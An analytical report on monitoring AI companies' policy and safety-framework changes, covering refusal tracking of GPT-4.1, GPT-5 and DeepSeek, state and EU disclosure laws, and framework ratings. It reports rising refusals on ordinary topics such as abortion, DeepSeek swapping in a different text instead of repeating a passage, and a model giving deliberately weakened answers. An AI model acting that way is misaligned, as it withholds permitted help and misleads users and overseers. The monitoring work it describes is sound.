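About every two weeks in the summer of 2025, the system ran all the pages through OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot. It tested DeepSeek's chatbot in both English and Chinese. It added GPT-5 after OpenAI released it in August. Every week it also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags harmful text. A program counted a response as a refusal if it contained an error code or a phrase such as "I can't repeat".

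GPT-5 refused least often, at 1.2% of pages, and GPT-4.1 most often, at 3.9%. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less, so the method detected a publicly known change, which is a useful check on it. The method also found an expected difference between a Chinese model and an American one, with DeepSeek refusing about 31% of pages on topics sensitive in China and GPT-5 refusing 0.4%.

Dai and colleagues found two sharp increases in refusals that OpenAI hadn't announced. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60%. There was no similar rise for GPT-5 or the moderation endpoint. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and about a week later GPT-4.1's reached 30%.

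These percentages represent only a few pages, because the researchers collected about ten for each topic. GPT-5's increase on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". With so few pages, chance could explain much of the change, since a model may answer a request one day and refuse it the next. The researchers therefore ran four of the pages another 100 times each.

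| Wikipedia page | Result in the regular run | Refusals in 100 further runs |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Refused | 88, and the other 12 responses avoided the task without openly refusing |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

The first and last rows show that GPT-4.1 wasn't refusing at random. The third shows that a single run can be misleading. If the model refuses a page 75% of the time, a single run has a one in four chance of making the page look unrestricted.

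Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion probably did increase. That seems right, but the further runs took place after the increase, so they show only that GPT-4.1 was refusing consistently by then. The evidence that it had answered consistently before comes from the regular rounds, which tried each page only once.

The cause is harder to establish. On September 3, 2025, Texas legislators passed a bill that would let private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication, and Dai and colleagues suggest OpenAI may have been responding to the debate. But the reasons given in GPT-5's refusals included "detailed medical instructions or dosages", which would also fit a general tightening of OpenAI's rules on medical advice. The researchers acknowledge that randomness or other system updates could explain the shifts. Their results justify asking OpenAI what it changed, but they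 don't prove that it adopted a new policy.

AI Watchman also misses changes that don't produce an open refusal. In April 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a passage about Taiwan, and it instead produced a text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". The system doesn't include such substitutions in its refusal rates because the researchers found them too laborious to detect automatically. It would probably have missed Fable 5's hidden limits too, because the model gave deliberately weakened answers instead of refusing.

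### Money, blocked pages and judgment

Tracking is easy to start but tedious to keep up. AI Lab Watch lasted about 17 months before its only maintainer stopped. Open Terms Archive asks for donations as well as volunteers. Tracking programs also need repairs whenever a website or a model changes. Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases when OpenAI moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

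Testing models costs more than saving web pages. One round of AI Watchman cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5. The researchers estimated that a year of weekly rounds would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in fees. Running every page 100 times, as they did for the four pages above, would raise the yearly total to more than $1 million.

Subscriptions give ConductAtlas a steadier income but also a reason to make small changes look important. Its record of the audio player includes an offer of "full clause-by-clause analysis" for customers on its compliance plan, which costs $249 a month. To its credit, the company has publicly withdrawn a false entry. A free tracker has different incentives, but without subscription income it may shut down within a year.

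Some pages are also hard to save. Many websites block automated visitors, and a site's owner can ask the Internet Archive to exclude its pages from the Wayback Machine. ConductAtlas uses its headless browser partly to get past such defenses, but still promises daily checks only "where we can". A redesign or a general defense against bots can also make a capture fail, so a failure doesn't show that a company is hiding something. But trackers can't exactly date an edit made during the resulting gap in the record.

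Trackers also have to judge how much a change matters, a problem that money and better software won't solve. ConductAtlas rates a clause mainly by its effect on users, such as the rights they give up or the costs they might face. That works for a privacy policy, but a safety framework gives users hardly any rights, as ConductAtlas notes in its entry for Anthropic's policy. A company could therefore weaken an important test without directly affecting any customer. ConductAtlas also considers how much discretion a company keeps, so its rating might catch a change like Google DeepMind's from "every 3 months" to "regularly".

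Human readers also make mistakes. The Open Terms Archive memo on OpenAI's 2024 usage policy, written by a person, did not mention that OpenAI had ended its ban on military use. Readers do best when they check for something specific, such as old promises that have no counterpart in the new text.

The hardest changes to detect are in how a company interprets a rule it hasn't edited. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the Preparedness Framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods. Adler and Mowshowitz, who had both criticized the 2025 revision, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. Whoever is right, comparing versions of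 the framework would have shown no change. The issue was visible on page 29 of the model's safety report, where OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

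## What laws and outside raters require of a change record

Trackers can show that a policy changed but can't make a company explain why. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to explain their changes to one kind of document. New York has adopted nearly the same rule. An EU code calls for more detail but lets companies keep much of it from the public.

### What the legal texts require

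California's law is SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. Its rules on policy changes apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days.

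The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification". A company therefore has to judge for itself, at least at first, whether it owes the public an explanation. Anthropic called its 2025 edit on insiders "a minor revision", although the new wording might have excluded a large share of its technical staff. Small edits can also add up. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and lengthens the interval by one month in each of three revisions. It might consider each revision too small to need a justification, yet the interval would have doubled to six months.

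SB 53 also sets no standard for the justification. A sentence such as "We are refining our approach as models advance" might be enough, though the words "for that modification" suggest the reason must concern the particular change.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes the same duty in almost identical words. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal alert, reports that the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to publish a required document, and up to $3 million for each later one.

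*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Following the code is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance in other ways. Those who sign the code must include a changelog with every update to their framework, material or not. The changelog must describe how and why the framework changed, and the update needs a version number and a date.

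Signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days of approving it. They have to publish a summary of the framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't specify whether the summary must include the changelog.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
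|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "material modification" | A "material modification" | Any update |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | The changelog comes with the update. The AI Office gets access within five business days of internal approval. |
| Content | The new text and a justification | The new text and a justification | How and why the framework changed, a version number and the date |
| Audience | The public | The public | The AI Office sees everything. The public may get a summary or nothing. |

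None of the three texts requires a redline, advance notice or a public copy of the old version. In California, a company could apparently work under a looser rule for up to 30 days while its website still showed the stricter one. SB 53 doesn't make clear whether this would break the company's duty to follow its published framework. A law that combined the EU's changelog requirement with California's public disclosure requirement would be considerably better than either.

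The EU code requires signatories to assess at least once a year whether they followed their own framework, and to record each failure and the reasons for it. Such a record could help outsiders settle accusations like AI Lab Watch's that OpenAI had ignored some promises before deleting them. But the code's passage on public transparency doesn't cover these assessments.

The duties also don't cover most documents other than frameworks. OpenAI's ban on military use was part of a usage policy, and Google's weapons pledge was part of its AI Principles, so a company that made a similar deletion today would probably not have to justify it. But California has a broader rule against materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company could arguably break it by describing a loosened safety rule as a "clarification", whether in a blog post or a changelog.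 The rule exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

### Which document's changes must a company justify?

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that Anthropic was the first major tech company to publish such a plan. Anthropic says the document covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It serves as the company's framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while Anthropic wrote that the Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy".

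OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as applying the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations. The Preparedness Framework also contains practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which is broad enough to cover all four documents. But the duty to justify changes seems to apply to the framework that a company publishes to meet the law, and Anthropic has designated its compliance framework for that purpose. On this reading, the law didn't require Anthropic to publish a justification when it rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026. OpenAI's two documents are more closely connected, so a new Preparedness Framework might also require changes to the compliance document. Only material changes to that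 document would then need a justification.

The split therefore puts promises that go beyond the law in a document whose changes the company may not have to explain. One reason to allow this is that companies would probably make fewer voluntary promises if the law penalized them for breaking them. Another is that a company that loosens its voluntary policy is still bound by its compliance framework. But the company can write that framework in short, general terms that would rarely need a material change.

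Outside raters may also be assessing a different document from the one the law covers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead of its compliance framework because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive.

Anthropic gave the fullest justification of a framework change in 2026, for version 3.0 of its voluntary policy. xAI's June 2026 rewrite is a better test of the law because xAI had stated that its December 2025 framework complied with California law. Six months later, xAI replaced that framework with one that had no numerical limits for deployment, which looks like a material change. If the new document serves the same legal purpose, xAI had to publish a justification by July 30. The document doesn't contain one, although a notice elsewhere on xAI's website could have met the requirement.

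Meta gave one general reason for its April 2026 revision but none for individual changes. If its framework is also its legal document, a regulator might have to decide whether one general reason can justify a whole set of changes.

### How raters score a revision

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it covers moderately well, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

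The criteria give equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these areas, for an overall score of 34%. Those scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, because version 3.0 came out after the assessment period closed. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

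| Developer | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |

The Emirati company G42 came third, with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. They also published their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42 got favorable treatment.

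The scores measure what a company promises in writing, and the researchers didn't check whether it keeps those promises. This partly explains why Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, although AI Lab Watch, which considered more kinds of evidence, had given Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while the researchers were working, which let them compare versions. They found that both companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification.

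| Developer and revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts would test its safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted copies of its publications |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | It would notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | It would update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) through red-teaming and new threat models | It may update them if monitoring after release shows a need |
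| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | A threshold for AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example | The threshold refers to "historical rates", without a number |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | No rule on competitors' models | When deciding on a release, it may consider how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose |

The timing of another xAI edit is more troubling. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, according to the study. The next month xAI published the final framework without those thresholds. They had appeared only in a draft, so xAI didn't necessarily break a rule by removing them, but a reader would want to know whether the test results influenced the edit.

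SaferAI's researchers argue that developers need change logs that give reasons. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell why a published rule has become looser. The company may have learned that the rule was badly designed, or it may have found the rule inconvenient. It may also have kept a strict internal practice and only simplified the public text. The researchers cite Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 of its safety policy as evidence that a developer can be more open about a major change.

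The argument is convincing, but the study doesn't show how common unjustified weakening is, because it compared versions from only two companies. Its scoring method also gives developers little reason to keep a better record. For transparency, the researchers scored how companies report on risks, describe their governance and share information, but not how they record changes. A company that replaced "will" with "may" would lose points whether or not it disclosed the edit.

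### Classifying notices and writing a model text

Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) classifies notices of policy changes by how far in advance they came, which channel the company used, and whether users could do anything about the change, such as opt out. The channels range from a press release or an email to a silent edit of the policy.

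The study applies this to 14 changes that YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok made, mostly in the second half of 2025. Seven of them came without advance notice. The study selected its examples to illustrate different kinds of notice, so this doesn't measure how often platforms fail to warn users. One mistake in the study shows why a rating system needs exact dates. It lists a YouTube privacy change under "30 days or more", but YouTube announced the change on July 29 and it took effect on August 13, 15 days later.

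Safety frameworks would score poorly on this scale. Facebook gave users ten weeks' notice before it began using their conversations with its AI to choose ads, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their revised frameworks on the day they announced them. The public can't opt out of a weaker safety test, so a comment period on a draft would be the closest thing to a chance to act.

METR (2025) has written a sample framework and released it into the public domain, so developers can copy it. The sample takes the point of view of an imaginary AI company and draws mainly on the EU code. In November 2025, METR (2025) published a diff for the sample framework, with a section on updates that includes a changelog. METR cautions that the sample may not fully meet the EU code and isn't necessarily what METR considers the best possible framework. Still, a developer that started from it would already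 have a changelog in its outline.

### The case against fuller disclosure

Cost is the weakest objection to a complete change record. Companies covered by SB 53 have revenues of more than $500 million, and a program can produce a redline in seconds. Accounting for every old promise after a complete rewrite takes more work, but the people who wrote the new version should already know what happened to most of them.

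Lawyers' time may be a larger expense, since each entry could become evidence against the company. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that detailed promises can expose a company to legal claims, but argue that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability. The same argument applies to change logs, though it is unlikely to reassure a company's lawyers.

Security is a more serious concern. If a company discovers that its filter misses a certain kind of request for help with weapons, and changes its testing rules while it looks for a fix, a full explanation of the change would tell attackers what to try. California and New York therefore let companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five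 years.

The public can't check whether a redaction protects a secret or hides something embarrassing. The EU code handles this better because the AI Office sees the unredacted text. A company can also usually disclose whether a rule became stricter or looser without giving the sensitive reason. In this example, it could write, "We have temporarily relaxed one of our testing rules and can't explain why until we fix a security problem."

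The hardest objection to answer is that a complete log could discourage honest revision. If every loosened rule leads to bad headlines, a company may keep rules on paper that it no longer follows, or write rules so vague that it never has to loosen them. The new laws could further encourage vague rules, because a company now risks a fine for breaking its own framework. According to SaferAI's study, the fine in California can reach $1 million per violation, and it's still unclear what counts as a violation.

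Some evidence suggests that explaining a policy change can reduce trust in a company. Anthropic explained the rewrite of its policy at length, and GovAI found that some people trusted the company less afterward. But hiding a change is also risky. Adler found a promise that OpenAI had left out of its changelog, and the omission itself drew attention. Greenblatt strongly disagreed with Anthropic's edit on insiders but credited the company for a page that made the edit easy to see.

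Raters could reduce the penalty for honesty by scoring the change record separately from the change itself. Suppose two companies stop requiring outside audits, but only one logs and explains the change. Both would get the same low score for the new rule, but the company that logged it would score higher for disclosure. Developers could also help themselves by logging the rules they tighten. OpenAI did not do this when it added a promise of a yearly review.

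A complete log might still make some companies more cautious about what they promise. The loss would be greater if they gave up useful commitments than if they gave up promises they never expected to keep.

### Does announcing a change keep the promise?

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law would ensure that companies' commitments to transparency "can't be abandoned quietly", in the words of an Anthropic blog post quoted by Wu. But people disagree about whether a company that openly abandons a safety promise has wronged those who relied on it.

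Those who think a company can change its framework without breaking its promise can point out that all twelve frameworks METR compared include a passage on updates, and that the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to explain changes but did not promise to avoid them. On this view, the promise was always to follow the current rules and to be open about revising them. SB 53 similarly lets a company change its framework at any time as long as it publishes the new text and a justification.

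The opposing view is that an explanation can't replace what the company promised. A borrower who publicly explains why they won't repay a loan still owes the money. Unlike most borrowers, Anthropic could rewrite its own terms, but the comparison helps explain why some readers felt misled when it dropped its general commitment to pause. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, so it offers little protection if the company can withdraw it at that point by publishing a good explanation.

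Part of the disagreement is about what frameworks are for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that current frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at letting outsiders hold them accountable. A company should revise an internal tool whenever it learns something. But Anthropic also presented its policy as a public commitment, which readers could reasonably expect to be harder to change.

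An update clause gives a company some right to change its policy, but the timing matters. If a company loosens a rule a year before any model could trigger it, critics have time to object and governments can consider a rule of their own. If it loosens the rule just before releasing a model that would have triggered it, the promise fails in the case it was written for. By this test, Anthropic's edit on insiders was hard to defend even though the company announced it, because it came just before the first release that needed the stricter security standard.

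A company could make its promises more dependable, while staying free to revise them, by delaying any change that loosens a rule. For example, it could apply the looser rule only to models it starts training after it publishes the change. Anthropic would then have had to protect Claude Opus 4 under the old wording on insiders. But a company would sometimes have to follow a rule it had good reason to think was mistaken, possibly for months. An exception for urgent cases could help, provided the company had to announce each use of it. Neither of the two state laws requires such a delay, nor do the EU code's rules on updates.
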